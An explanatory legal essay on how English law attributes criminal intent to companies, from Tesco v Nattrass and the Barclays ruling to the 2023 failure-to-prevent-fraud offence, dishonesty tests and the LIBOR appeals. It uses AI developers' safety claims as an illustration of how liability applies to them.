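# UK failure-to-prevent offences and senior manager accountability as alternatives to proving intent

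## Why is it hard to prove that a large company meant to deceive?

In England and Wales a company is a legal person and can commit crimes. For most serious crimes, however, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act, and a company has no mind. Courts therefore have to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. For half a century they counted so few people that prosecutors could seldom convict a large company of fraud.

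Parliament has since passed rules that make a company's intent easier to prove or remove the need to prove it, through senior manager accountability and failure-to-prevent offences. These rules may matter to AI developers, who publish safety representations, meaning statements about how safe their systems are, how they tested them and what safeguards they apply. A false representation may be a lie, an honest mistake or a convenient belief that nobody examined, and the criminal law treats these very differently.

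### The mental element

Lawyers divide most offences into an act and a mental element. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), a paper by the Law Commission, which reviews English law for the government, describes the usual mental elements: intention, knowledge, dishonesty, and recklessness, which means seeing a risk and unreasonably running it. Fraud by false representation, under the Fraud Act 2006, combines several of these, so a false statement alone is not enough. The speaker must know that the statement is, or might be, untrue or misleading. The speaker must also be dishonest by the standards of ordinary people, judged on the facts as the speaker believed them, and must intend to make a gain or to expose someone to a loss.

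A company has no mind of its own, so to convict it of a crime with a mental element, a court needs a rule of attribution, which decides when a person's act and state of mind count as the company's. Civil courts rarely face this difficulty, because an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer is blameless. Criminal courts apply a similar rule to some regulatory offences that require no guilty mind. For example, the owners of one newsagent's shop were guilty of selling a lottery ticket to a child under 16, although an assistant had made the sale in their absence.

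For crimes that require a guilty mind, the courts generally apply the identification doctrine. Under it, only a person who represents the company's "directing mind and will" can make the company guilty. That person need not carry out the act. If a director decides on a misleading statement for the company's gain and has an unsuspecting press officer issue it, the company has committed the offence and the press officer has not. Proving the company's guilt becomes difficult when the person with the guilty mind ranks below the directors.

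### Tesco v Nattrass

The leading authority on that point is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In September 1969 a poster in the window of a Tesco store in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder at a shilling off, for 2s. 11d. A pensioner had to pay the full price of 3s. 11d. because the specially marked packets had run out. The evening before, an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary packets without telling the store manager, who wrote "all special offers O.K." in his daily record without checking that shelf. The pensioner complained, and magistrates fined the company £25 under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968.

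The Act gave traders a defence if they could prove that the offence was due to "another person" and that they had themselves taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed the manager, so its defence depended on whether he counted as a separate person from the company. Tesco owned several hundred stores, and each manager worked under a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and finally the board. The judges held that the board had set up a proper system of training and supervision and had never delegated its own functions to the managers. They therefore attributed the carelessness to the manager rather than to Tesco, and overturned the conviction.

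In the reasoning that later courts have quoted most, Lord Reid said that a corporation, unlike a living person, has no mind of its own and no hands to carry out its intentions, so it must act through people. Someone senior enough acts as the company rather than merely representing it. Normally this means the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. A board can also give a delegate full discretion to carry out part of its functions independently, and within that area the delegate's mind also counts as the company's. The other judges used slightly different tests. Lord Diplock looked to the company's formal constitution, while Viscount Dilhorne looked to whoever was in actual control and answered to nobody else for it.

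Nobody had accused Tesco of deceit, and the case was decided on a defence about taking care, but it became the general test for crimes of dishonesty. Counsel for the prosecutor had warned that "the more remote the owner, the less likely is he to be convicted". Within weeks, a Member of Parliament complained to the Commons that no one had expected a large company to escape by blaming one of its managers, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of debates. The minister saw no need to change the law.

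### The Barclays case

After 1971, lawyers generally assumed that the guilt of one director was enough to convict a company. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud, relied on much more than that when it charged Barclays over two fundraisings during the 2008 banking crisis.

Barclays wanted private capital to avoid a government rescue, and investors from Qatar were willing to provide some. The published documents for the first fundraising put the investors' commission at 1.5%. According to the SFO, the Qatari side had insisted on 3.25%, and Barclays paid the difference through a one-page agreement to buy £42 million of "advisory services" that nobody expected to receive. A second agreement, for £280 million, accompanied the second fundraising. If the SFO was right, the statements to the market were false. It alleged that the chief executive and the group finance director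 were parties to the fraud. The individuals denied dishonesty. Four of them stood trial and were acquitted, the last three by the end of February 2020, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of the bank's leading barrister.

The courts had considered the bank's own liability earlier, and in doing so the judges had to assume that everything the SFO alleged was true. The Crown Court still dismissed the charges against Barclays in May 2018, and the High Court refused to revive them that November in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018).

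Lord Justice Davis, who gave the second ruling, examined who had the power to make each decision. The board of seventeen had reserved changes to the bank's capital for itself, and had then entrusted the fundraisings to a committee on which non-executive directors were to be the majority at every meeting. The executives could negotiate with Qatar, but they could not commit the bank to the fundraising as a whole or issue the documents that contained the alleged lies. The judge held that the prosecution had to show that the executives had "entire autonomy to do the deal", and that some autonomy was not enough. He also held that what the chief executive knew, and had kept from the committee, could not count as the committee's knowledge.

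On the assumed facts, the executives had deceived their own board. This helped the bank's defence, because if they had to trick the decision-makers, they were not the decision-makers themselves. Davis thought this result was right in principle, though it seems odd at first. He pointed out that, on the SFO's argument, Barclays would have been just as guilty as if the whole committee had joined the plot, and would have been guilty of conspiracy even if the committee had discovered the scheme and stopped it.

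These are good points about blame, and aggrieved investors could still sue. But the board and the bank had declared in the prospectus for the first fundraising that they took responsibility for its accuracy, and the criminal law could not hold the bank to that. The idea of "full discretion", which in 1971 had been a way to include people below the board, excluded two directors at the very top in the Barclays case. The Law Commission concluded that the ruling was consistent with Tesco but narrower than many observers had believed the law to be, though some practitioners told it that the law had not changed.

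### Why size protects a company

The owner of a single shop puts up the posters, fills the shelves and counts the stock, so if a poster is a lie, the person who lied is also the directing mind. In a national chain, several layers of management separate the person who puts up the poster from the directing mind, and under the doctrine, only the intent of people in the top layer counts as the company's.

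Davis rejected the suspicion that companies delegate to escape prosecution, reasoning that the board of an international bank cannot follow every transaction and has to delegate. That is surely true, but it does not answer the complaint that the law discourages close supervision, since what directors learn may make their company guilty. In an example from the Law Commission, a company is guilty if its board hands everything over to a chief executive who uses the firm for fraud. If the board keeps up some supervision, but too little to notice the fraud, the company is not guilty, because the chief executive no longer has full discretion and the board has no guilty knowledge.

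Courts have sometimes avoided this result by reading a special rule of attribution into a particular statute. In 1993, in another case against Tesco, the High Court treated a shop employee's knowledge as the company's when Tesco was charged with selling an age-restricted video to a child. The judges reasoned that Parliament could not have meant the offence to apply to lone shopkeepers but not to chains. In the Barclays case, neither court would do the same for fraud. The Crown Court judge thought it much easier to find such a rule in a narrow statute than in one as broad as the Fraud Act, which prosecutors can still use against small firms, and against large firms for decisions their boards made collectively.

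### Divided knowledge and convenient beliefs

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer knows that a system failed a safety test. A colleague in communications, who has not seen the result, announces that the system passed every test. The engineer never reads the announcement. Together they know enough to show that the statement is false, but neither has lied.

English law does not combine two people's states of mind to establish dishonesty. The authority is *Armstrong v Strain*, a civil deceit case reported in 1952. An agent had unknowingly said something untrue, and the agent's principal knew the true facts but not what the agent was saying. Lord Devlin said that one cannot "add an innocent state of mind to an innocent state of mind" and arrive at a dishonest one. This is hard to fault, since dishonesty describes how one person's conduct relates to what that person believes. But it makes dishonesty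 harder to prove in a large organisation, because the more finely the work is divided, the less likely it is that any one person knows all the relevant facts.

Negligence is different because it is a lack of care, and several people's failures can add up to one. In an example the Law Commission borrowed from the Canadian government, three employees each switch off one of a factory's three safety systems, trusting the other two to work. The company could be grossly careless even if none of them was a criminal. English judges were slow to accept even this. The LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), a case note from a London solicitors' association, records the Court of Appeal's ruling that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identified individual was also guilty of it. Parliament replaced that rule with a separate corporate offence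 in 2007.

Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately not checking it, and the law can treat it as knowledge. An executive who suspects that test results are bad and asks not to see them is at risk, but the company is at risk only if that executive ranks high enough to count as its directing mind.

Motivated reasoning, which means sincerely believing something because it is convenient, is harder to prosecute than wilful blindness. A manager whose launch date depends on a good result may come to believe that an unfavourable test was badly designed. That manager suspects nothing, so has not turned a blind eye, and a legal test of dishonesty that starts from what the person believed will usually favour them. A manager who still had doubts could be guilty of fraud, which covers statements that the speaker knows might be untrue, but the prosecutor would have to prove to the criminal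 standard that this particular manager had those doubts.

### The reform debate

In November 2020 the government asked the Law Commission to review the law. The Commission received 45 written responses to its consultation and published its options paper in June 2022. The Law Commission's *Summary Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* (2022) explains that the Commission set out some options and ruled out others, but did not recommend any.

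The Law Commission ruled out the American rule that makes a company guilty of almost any crime an employee commits on the job and partly for the company's benefit. It thought this rule too broad and too generous to prosecutors. It also rejected an Australian model that looks for fault in a company's culture, which had seen little use and could not accommodate dishonesty. The government could still keep the identification doctrine or extend it to senior managers, and in either case consider a new offence of failing to prevent fraud. The Law Commission had no doubt that the existing doctrine obstructed the prosecution of large companies. It said that extending the doctrine to senior managers would narrow the gap between large and small firms but not close it, because managers in a small firm work closer to any misconduct.

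The Law Commission's project page, *Corporate criminal liability*, records that Parliament took up both ideas in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. With an older regime in finance, there are now three rules to compare with the identification doctrine.

The failure-to-prevent offence for fraud applies when an associated person, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, commits a fraud meant to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

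The senior manager rule makes a company guilty of a crime that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Under the 2023 Act the rule covered only economic offences, but since June 2026 it has covered every offence. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that good procedures are no defence.

The duty of responsibility applies to senior managers approved to hold designated posts in regulated financial firms. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

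Each rule covers some cases that the identification doctrine misses. For each, the question is whether it removes the need to prove intent or only changes whose intent must be proved.

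## Whose dishonesty still has to be proved?

Under the failure-to-prevent offence, a prosecutor must prove that an individual had a guilty mind but need not prove that the company had one, so what its directors knew or wanted is irrelevant. Subject to the defence about its procedures, a large organisation is guilty under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* whenever an associated person "commits a fraud offence intending to benefit" it or, in most cases, a client whom the person serves on its behalf. On facts like those alleged against Barclays, a prosecutor would no longer have to show that the executives were the bank's directing mind. It would be enough to prove that they, or anyone else working for the bank, had committed a listed fraud intending to benefit it.

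The case against the individual is no easier to prove than before. A person "commits" a fraud offence only if every element of it is present, including the required state of mind. Section 199 also requires an intention to benefit the organisation or its client, so it does not cover a fraud that an employee intends to benefit only themselves.

### The offences on the list

Schedule 13 to the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* lists the offences that an organisation can be liable for failing to prevent. For England and Wales, these are cheating the public revenue, false accounting, false statements by company directors, fraudulent trading, and three offences under the Fraud Act 2006 (fraud, taking part in a sole trader's fraudulent business, and obtaining services dishonestly). The list also includes the Northern Irish versions of false accounting and the directors' offence,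 and the Scottish common-law offences of fraud, uttering (presenting a forged document as genuine) and embezzlement. Helping or encouraging someone to commit any of these offences also counts.

Four of the offences could cover a false statement by a company's staff.

| Offence | What the person does | What the person must have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation (Fraud Act 2006, section 2) | Makes an untrue or misleading statement | Knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading; is dishonest; intends a gain or a loss |
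| False statements by company directors (Theft Act 1968, section 19) | As an officer of the company, publishes a written statement or account that is misleading, false or deceptive on a material point | Knows that it is, or may be, misleading, false or deceptive; intends to deceive the company's members or creditors about its affairs |
| False accounting (Theft Act 1968, section 17) | Falsifies, destroys or conceals an accounting record, or uses a misleading one when giving information | Is dishonest; has a gain in view or intends a loss; when using a misleading record, knows that it is or may be misleading |
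| Fraudulent trading (Companies Act 2006, section 993) | Takes part in carrying on a company's business to defraud creditors or for another fraudulent purpose | Takes part knowingly and dishonestly |

The directors' offence requires no intended gain, but the officer must mean to deceive members or creditors, so a lie aimed only at customers or a regulator falls outside it. False accounting requires a document made or needed for an accounting purpose, which an advertisement or a technical report seldom is. Fraudulent trading fits a dishonest course of business better than a single statement. The relevant offence for most false public statements is therefore fraud by false representation. Keeping silent can also be fraud, but only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the information and dishonestly withheld it.

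Conspiracy to defraud, an agreement to cheat someone, is not on the list of offences for failure to prevent fraud, so a prosecutor has to find a listed offence that somebody completed or helped to complete. Conspiracy to defraud does appear in Schedule 12 to the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which listed the crimes covered by the original senior manager rule.

Ministers can add to Schedule 13 by regulation, but only offences of dishonesty, offences similar in character to those already listed, and certain money laundering offences. They probably could not use this power to make a company liable for an employee's merely careless statement. That would probably need a new Act.

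### Section 2 of the Fraud Act

Suppose a boiler manufacturer's sales director tells a housing association that a new model is safe when it is not. Whether this is fraud depends almost entirely on the director's state of mind.

Section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* applies to representations of fact or law, including representations about someone's state of mind. A director who says "I believe the boiler is safe" is therefore making a statement about their own belief, which is untrue if they do not believe it. The representation must also be false, which the Act defines more narrowly than ordinary English does. An inaccurate statement is false only if the speaker "knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading". If the boiler leaks carbon monoxide but the director is certain that it does not, the statement is not a false representation under section 2.

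An accurate statement can still be fraudulent if it is misleading. "It passed every test we completed" is misleading if the engineers abandoned the one test it was failing, and a director who says it knowing this commits fraud if the other elements of the offence are present.

The words "might be" extend the offence to speakers who are in doubt. Read literally, they go very far, because any sensible engineer knows that a claim about a complicated machine might be wrong. The separate requirement of dishonesty stops ordinary scientific modesty from becoming a crime. An engineer who has tested a boiler properly and says it is safe, while accepting that nobody is infallible, has done nothing that ordinary people would call dishonest. It is different if the engineer hides from the buyer a specific reason to doubt the result.

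Finally, the speaker must intend a gain or loss of money or other property, so a lie told only to avoid embarrassment is not fraud. The gain may be someone else's, such as an employer's, and keeping what one already has counts as a gain. The intended gain or loss does not have to happen.

The person who lies must also intend the lie to bring about the gain or loss. The LCCSA's *R v Stephanie Rae Gilbert* (2012) records the Court of Appeal's ruling that a jury has to decide whether that causal link existed. The prosecution alleged that Gilbert was a party to giving a bank false information when her family's company opened an account. According to the judgment published by the National Archives, nobody asked for an overdraft then or later, so it was not obvious what anyone expected to gain from the lie itself. For a company selling a product, the link is usually plain when the statement goes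 to a buyer, but weaker when it goes to a journalist.

### Dishonesty and unreasonable beliefs

The Supreme Court set out the modern test of dishonesty in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). In 2012 the professional gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million at a London casino. He had noticed tiny irregularities in the pattern on the backs of the cards, and he pretended to be superstitious so that the croupier would turn the valuable cards round, which let him recognise them. The casino refused to pay and Ivey sued. The court held that he had cheated, even though he sincerely regarded his method as legitimate.

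A jury now decides what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, and then whether, given that knowledge or belief, the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Under the earlier test, from *Ghosh* (1982), the jury also had to be sure that the defendant realised that ordinary people would call the conduct dishonest. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement because it favoured defendants with the most warped standards.

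Ivey's was a civil case that did not depend on criminal dishonesty, so what the judges said about criminal trials was not binding, as Law360 (2020) explained. The Court of Appeal settled the matter in *R v Barton and Booth* (2020). David Barton ran a luxury care home and exploited its wealthy residents. A jury had convicted him on ten counts, including fraud and false accounting. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The criminal dishonesty test* notes that five appeal judges firmly rejected the old test in favour of the new one.

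The change from *Ghosh* to *Ivey* makes convictions easier in only one kind of case. A sales director who called a boiler safe, knowing it had failed its test, might have escaped conviction under *Ghosh* if they thought that everyone in the trade exaggerates and that no harm was done. Under *Ivey*, the director's own moral standards are no defence. But if the director believed that the test rig was faulty and the boiler was sound, the jury must judge the statement as if that belief were true, so it would not be dishonest.

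The Supreme Court said in *Ivey* that the defendant's belief need not be reasonable, but that its reasonableness is evidence, often decisive, of whether the defendant really held it. In practice this helps the prosecution considerably, because the more absurd a belief is, the less likely a jury is to accept that an intelligent person held it. But if the jury thinks the director may have held the belief, it must acquit.

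In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had announced in a prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. The company needed official consent, which the directors took for granted and did not get. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud, because they had honestly believed what they wrote, however poor their grounds. The next year Parliament dealt with careless belief by creating a separate civil liability, and left the meaning of fraud unchanged. Directors now had to compensate investors for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

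### Choosing not to know

A defence of honest belief seems to give people a reason not to ask questions. The courts can counter this, but only when a person suspects something. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), the House of Lords said that a court may infer knowledge from evidence that defendants deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious, or did not ask because they suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed.

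The leading case on section 2 is *R v Augunas*. The LCCSA's *R v Darius Augunas* (2013) records that the Court of Appeal quashed the defendant's fraud convictions because the trial judge had not made clear to the jury whether the test of knowledge was subjective or objective. The test is subjective, so the defendant must actually have known that the representation might be untrue. It is not enough that the defendant ought to have seen this, or that any reasonable person would have. But the court added that someone who wilfully ignores obvious doubts does have this knowledge.

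How strong the suspicion must be depends on the context. In a shipping insurance case in 2001, the House of Lords held that suspicion amounts to "blind-eye" knowledge only if it is firmly grounded and aimed at specific facts. The Court of Appeal required less in *Regina v Da Silva* (2006), which concerned a money laundering offence that requires only suspicion. The defendant had to think that there was a "more than fanciful" possibility that the facts existed, and a vague feeling of unease was not enough. In *Pace and Another v Regina* (2014), the same court allowed the appeals of two scrap metal dealers, accused of attempting to deal in stolen metal, because the offence required them to know, not just suspect, that the metal was criminal property.

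Suspicion is closer to knowledge in fraud by false representation, since the speaker only has to know that the statement *might* be untrue. A sales director who thinks there is a real possibility that the boiler is dangerous arguably already knows that calling it safe might be untrue, whether or not he has avoided the test report. This is an inference from the wording of the offence, as *Da Silva* and *Pace* concerned other offences. It suggests that a prosecutor will often find it simpler to prove that a defendant had doubts than that he decided not to look.

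Either way, the prosecution must prove that the doubt was real, though a director's instruction to colleagues not to put test results in writing is good evidence of it.

### Opinions that suit the speaker

The law on convenient opinions became clearer in July 2025, when the UK Supreme Court, in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), overturned two of the best-known convictions that followed the financial crisis.

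Both cases concerned benchmark interest rates. For the London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR), each bank on a panel submitted a daily figure for the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The organisers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the figures and averaged the rest, and contracts worth well over $300 trillion used the result. A bank usually had not borrowed at the relevant moment, so its figure was an estimate. Tom Hayes, who traded at UBS and then Citigroup, asked submitters for high or low figures, depending on which would help his trades. Carlo Palombo, of Barclays, did much the same with the euro equivalent, EURIBOR. Juries convicted both men of conspiracy to defraud.

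Hayes admitted trying to influence the figures but said he had never asked for a dishonest one. If a bank might have had to pay anything from 2.50% to 2.53%, he argued, each figure in that range was a fair answer, and he asked only for the one that suited him. The trial judge in effect prevented the jury from considering this defence. He directed them that a submission which took any account of commercial advantage was, as a matter of law, not a genuine assessment, even if the submitter would otherwise have given the same figure.

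Lord Leggatt, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that this was wrong. Anyone who submitted a figure represented that it was his or her opinion of the borrowing rate. Whether the submitter really held that opinion is a fact about the submitter's mind, so it was for the jury to decide. A wish to profit might explain a lie, and a jury could treat it as evidence of one, but a statement is "not rendered true or false by the motivation" behind it. Lord Leggatt thought it tendentious to say that a submitter who gave his or her best estimate, 2.53%, had made a false statement merely by noticing that the figure was profitable.

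The ruling did not clear the traders' conduct. Lord Leggatt said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted each trader. He also accepted that the LIBOR rules, properly read, did not let banks take their trading positions into account, but breaking those rules is not the same as misstating one's opinion.

He also did not hold that any figure within a plausible range is safe. An American appeal court had come close to holding that in 2022, in a case about Deutsche Bank. The bank's submitter had been going to submit 4.29%, but he submitted 4.295% after a request from a colleague whose traders would gain from a higher rate. The court acquitted the two defendants because nobody had shown that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In English law, the question would be whether the submitter thought the rate was 4.295%. If he thought it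 was 4.29% and added the rest as a favour, the statement was false, even though no one could prove the true rate.

The Supreme Court held only that the law does not prevent an opinion shaped by commercial interest from being genuine. Hayes's defence was about a submitter consciously choosing between figures they considered equally good. In motivated reasoning, by contrast, the speaker's interest affects the belief itself without the speaker noticing. The court did not discuss that situation, but its reasoning seems to cover it, because Lord Leggatt's test of honesty does not include where a belief came from. He said that whether an answer is honest depends on how the speaker understands the question and expects others to understand the answer, and on whether the answer matches "what that person actually believes".

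On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal also quashed the convictions of Alex Pabon, Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo (*Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed*, 2026). ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reported that the SFO did not oppose the appeals and had decided not to retry Hayes and Palombo. Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank, who had pleaded guilty. Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026) reported his argument that he had entered the plea on the wrong legal basis. The judges said they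 would give their reasons later.

Courts had now quashed eight of the nine convictions in the SFO's investigation, all because of errors of law and not because they found the men honest. The charge throughout was conspiracy to defraud, which is not on the list of offences that an organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent. Lord Leggatt's reasoning still matters for the offences on that list, because he traced the traders' duty not to misstate their opinions to section 2 of the Fraud Act.

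### When everyone believes the statement

In the boiler example, a dangerous product could be launched without anyone lying. The test engineer might have persuaded himself that the failed test was a fault in the rig, while the sales director trusts the engineer and the board trusts them both. They all stand to gain from the launch. But if none of them knows that the safety claim might be untrue, none has made a false representation under section 2. The other listed offences do not apply either, because each requires a dishonest purpose or an intent to deceive. Without an underlying fraud, the company has not committed the failure-to-prevent offence.

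Under section 199, a company's procedures matter only as a defence, once the prosecutor has proved that an associated person committed fraud. Having poor procedures is not itself a crime under that section. A manufacturer that never checks its engineers' excuses therefore does not commit this offence as long as its staff believe them, though it may well be liable under other laws, such as those on product safety.

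The result changes if even one associated person has real doubts about the claim and dishonestly helps to make it. An engineer who knows that the rig was working, but gives the sales director a false report so that the company can sell the boiler, commits the fraud himself, however junior he is and even if everyone above him is innocent. Proving it will usually depend on some record of what he thought at the time. A company whose engineers write down their doubts is therefore easier to prosecute than one whose engineers write nothing down, even though it is probably safer to buy a boiler from the first company.

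## How does the failure-to-prevent-fraud offence work?

The offence of failing to prevent fraud came into force on 1 September 2025. To convict an organisation, a prosecutor must prove that it was large, that an associated person committed a listed fraud, and that this person intended to benefit the organisation or someone it serves. Even then, the organisation can avoid conviction by proving the defence about its procedures.

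A hypothetical company maintains lifts. In 2025 it had a turnover of £41 million, assets of £12 million and an average of 310 employees. In March 2026 one of its sales staff bids for a £2.4 million hospital contract. The hospital requires every engineer to hold a safety certificate. She knows that 22 of the company's 60 engineers do not have one, but writes that they all do. The company wins the contract and pays her a 3% commission of £72,000. Her directors do not know that she lied.

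She has committed fraud by false representation. Whether the company has also committed a crime depends on the rest of section 199.

### Which organisations are large enough

The offence applies to large incorporated bodies and partnerships, British or foreign. These include NHS trusts and incorporated charities, but not police forces or government departments, according to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024). Under section 201 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, an organisation is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud. Under section 202, a parent company's size depends on the combined figures for its whole group.

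| Measure | Single organisation | Parent company and its group |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | More than £36 million | More than £36 million net, or £43.2 million gross |
| Balance sheet total | More than £18 million | More than £18 million net, or £21.6 million gross |
| Average number of employees | More than 250 | More than 250 |

The net figures leave out dealings between members of the group, and the gross figures include them.

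The lift company counts as large because it meets the turnover and staff conditions, although its balance sheet is too small to meet the third. With 240 employees, it would have met only one condition, and section 199 would not have applied unless the company had a large parent. Only people with employment contracts count towards the 250, so a firm that relies on freelancers may stay below the limit.

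Because the test uses the previous year's figures, a fast-growing company is outside the offence for the whole year in which it first meets the conditions. If a fraud runs from one financial year into the next, the court treats it as having happened on the last day of the fraud.

The government exempted smaller organisations from the offence because prosecutors could already convict them more easily than large ones and because it did not want to burden them disproportionately, according to the Home Office's impact assessment, *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024). The Home Office estimated that up to 24,900 organisations were in scope. Well over 99% of businesses are small or medium-sized, but large businesses account for almost half of turnover and almost 40% of employment.

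The argument is convincing for a firm of ten people, where the owner probably knows what the sales staff are promising. It is weaker for a firm of 240, where a sales employee may rank well below anyone whose guilt the law would attribute to the company.

In 2023, the House of Lords voted for the offence to cover organisations of all sizes, according to *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill House of Lords update* (2023) by CIOT, a professional body for tax advisers. Two Conservative peers had proposed the change, and the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption urged the government to accept it. The Commons reversed the change that September, according to CIOT's *Government reverse Lords defeats on Economic Crime Bill*.

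Ministers can change the thresholds by regulation, or remove the size condition, after consulting the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice. The thresholds had not changed by July 2026, when Irwin Mitchell's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 (ECCTA)* (2026), a law firm's summary, listed the same figures.

### Whose frauds count

An organisation's employees, agents and subsidiaries are always associated persons. Anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation is also an associated person. A court decides whether someone performs such services by looking at all the circumstances, not just the contract, so a subcontractor can be an associated person without contracting directly with the organisation.

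The Home Office's guidance on the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* excludes people who provide services *to* an organisation, such as its external lawyers, accountants and engineers, from its "associated persons". But section 199 covers services performed "for or on behalf of" the organisation, which in ordinary English includes an outside accountant's work for a client. The guidance is only advisory, so a court could take a wider view.

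It also limits the offence to frauds that people commit while acting as associated persons. Parliament wrote that limit into the 2017 tax-evasion offences but not into section 199. The difference may seldom matter, since a fraud in someone's private life is rarely meant to benefit their employer.

Special rules apply to groups of companies. If the lift company had been too small to qualify but belonged to a large property group, it could still be guilty, because a subsidiary of a large parent is liable when its own employee commits a fraud intending to benefit it. If the employee had instead falsified the lift company's figures to help the parent raise a loan, the parent could be guilty. The parent could also be guilty if the subsidiary itself, acting through its senior people, committed a fraud to benefit the parent or the parent's clients.

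The Home Office says that a parent company is responsible for a subsidiary's fraud only if the fraud was intended to benefit the parent. But section 199 covers indirect benefits, and a parent usually profits when its subsidiary does, so a court may have to decide whether an employee who was thinking only of the subsidiary's sales also intended to benefit the parent.

The prosecutor does not have to charge the individual. *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (Miller, 2025), a barrister's commentary on the guidance, notes that charging them may be impossible or undesirable if, for example, they have fled abroad or are seriously ill, or a key witness refuses to testify. But without a conviction of the individual, the prosecutor must prove at the company's trial, to the criminal standard, that this person committed the fraud.

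### The intention to benefit

The fraudster only has to intend to benefit the organisation or its client, so the lift company could be guilty even if the hospital had spotted the lie and given the contract to someone else. The benefit can be indirect and doesn't have to be money. In one of the Home Office's examples, a technical manager falsifies pollution data so that the company avoids a regulator's penalties.

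The offence can apply even if the sales employee says she cared only about her £72,000 commission. Under the Home Office's guidance, which covers an almost identical case, benefiting the employer need not be the fraudster's only or main motive, and a court can infer that a salesperson whose commission depends on a sale intended the sale too. If she had invented travel expenses instead, the company would have been her victim and section 199 would not apply.

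Cases between these two are harder. An engineer might falsify a test result only to hide his own mistake, but the company also gains because it can sell the product on time. The Home Office says the offence covers selfish frauds that "will also benefit the organisation", which comes close to treating a side effect as an intention. The Act requires intention, and a court may insist on better evidence of it.

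Fraud intended to benefit a client matters most to firms that test, certify or advise. The Home Office gives the example of an overseas laboratory that tests heating appliances for a small British manufacturer. The laboratory's manager falsifies the results so that the appliances qualify for a government subsidy. The laboratory could be guilty of the offence because its manager meant to benefit its client. On the Home Office's reading of "associated person", the manufacturer would not be liable for the manager's fraud, because the laboratory provides its service to the manufacturer, not on its behalf.

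An organisation does not commit the offence if it is itself the victim of a fraud committed for a client's benefit. For example, a bank has not committed the offence if its employee helps a client obtain a loan from it with forged documents. This exception applies only to frauds for clients. According to the Home Office, the fraud must harm the organisation or be meant to harm it, and damage to its reputation when the fraud comes to light is not enough.

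### The link to the UK

The offence applies only if the underlying fraud is an offence under the law of some part of the UK. Sections 199 to 206 set no other geographical limit. The Home Office says this normally requires part of the fraud, or the resulting gain or loss, to take place in the UK. An American company could therefore be guilty if its employee in London lied to a customer, or if an employee in New York defrauded customers in Leeds. A British company would not be guilty if its staff in Brazil defrauded Brazilians and no part of the fraud, gain or loss took place in the UK.

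The Home Office's documents differ on whether the offence covers failed frauds committed entirely abroad. Its guidance requires an actual gain or loss in the UK, while its impact assessment suggests that an intended gain or loss is enough for some offences. The difference could affect whether a foreign company is liable when an employee abroad tries and fails to cheat a British buyer.

### Penalties

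An organisation convicted in the Crown Court faces an unlimited fine. In England and Wales, prosecutors can also offer a deferred prosecution agreement, a court-approved settlement that suspends the prosecution while the organisation pays a penalty and meets conditions. These agreements are not available in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

Managers are not personally liable under section 199 for merely failing to prevent a fraud, for example by ignoring warnings about the training budget. The company is liable, and its shareholders ultimately bear the cost of any fine. A director who took part in, helped or encouraged the fraud can still be prosecuted for that fraud.

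### The defence

Section 199(4) of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* gives the organisation a defence if, when the fraud took place, it had the prevention procedures that "it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect". The defence is only needed once an associated person has committed a fraud, so the procedures have already failed at least once. If that failure were conclusive, the defence could never succeed, so the court has to consider what the organisation could reasonably have been expected to do beforehand.

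Suppose the lift company required someone outside the sales team to check every factual claim in a bid against its records, and the employee got past the check by forging 22 certificates. The company would have a good argument that its procedures were reasonable. Its argument would be poor if the only safeguard was an annual online course, and worse if managers had heard complaints about earlier bids and done nothing. Introducing a proper check after the hospital complained would not create a defence, although it might affect the prosecutor's decision.

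An organisation can also defend itself by showing that it was reasonable to have no fraud prevention procedures. The Home Office gives the example of a public authority that has to act quickly in an unforeseen crisis, though even then the authority should introduce procedures as soon as it reasonably can. The Home Office also says it will "rarely be considered reasonable" not to have made even a risk assessment, so an organisation relying on this defence will usually need written evidence that it considered the need for procedures.

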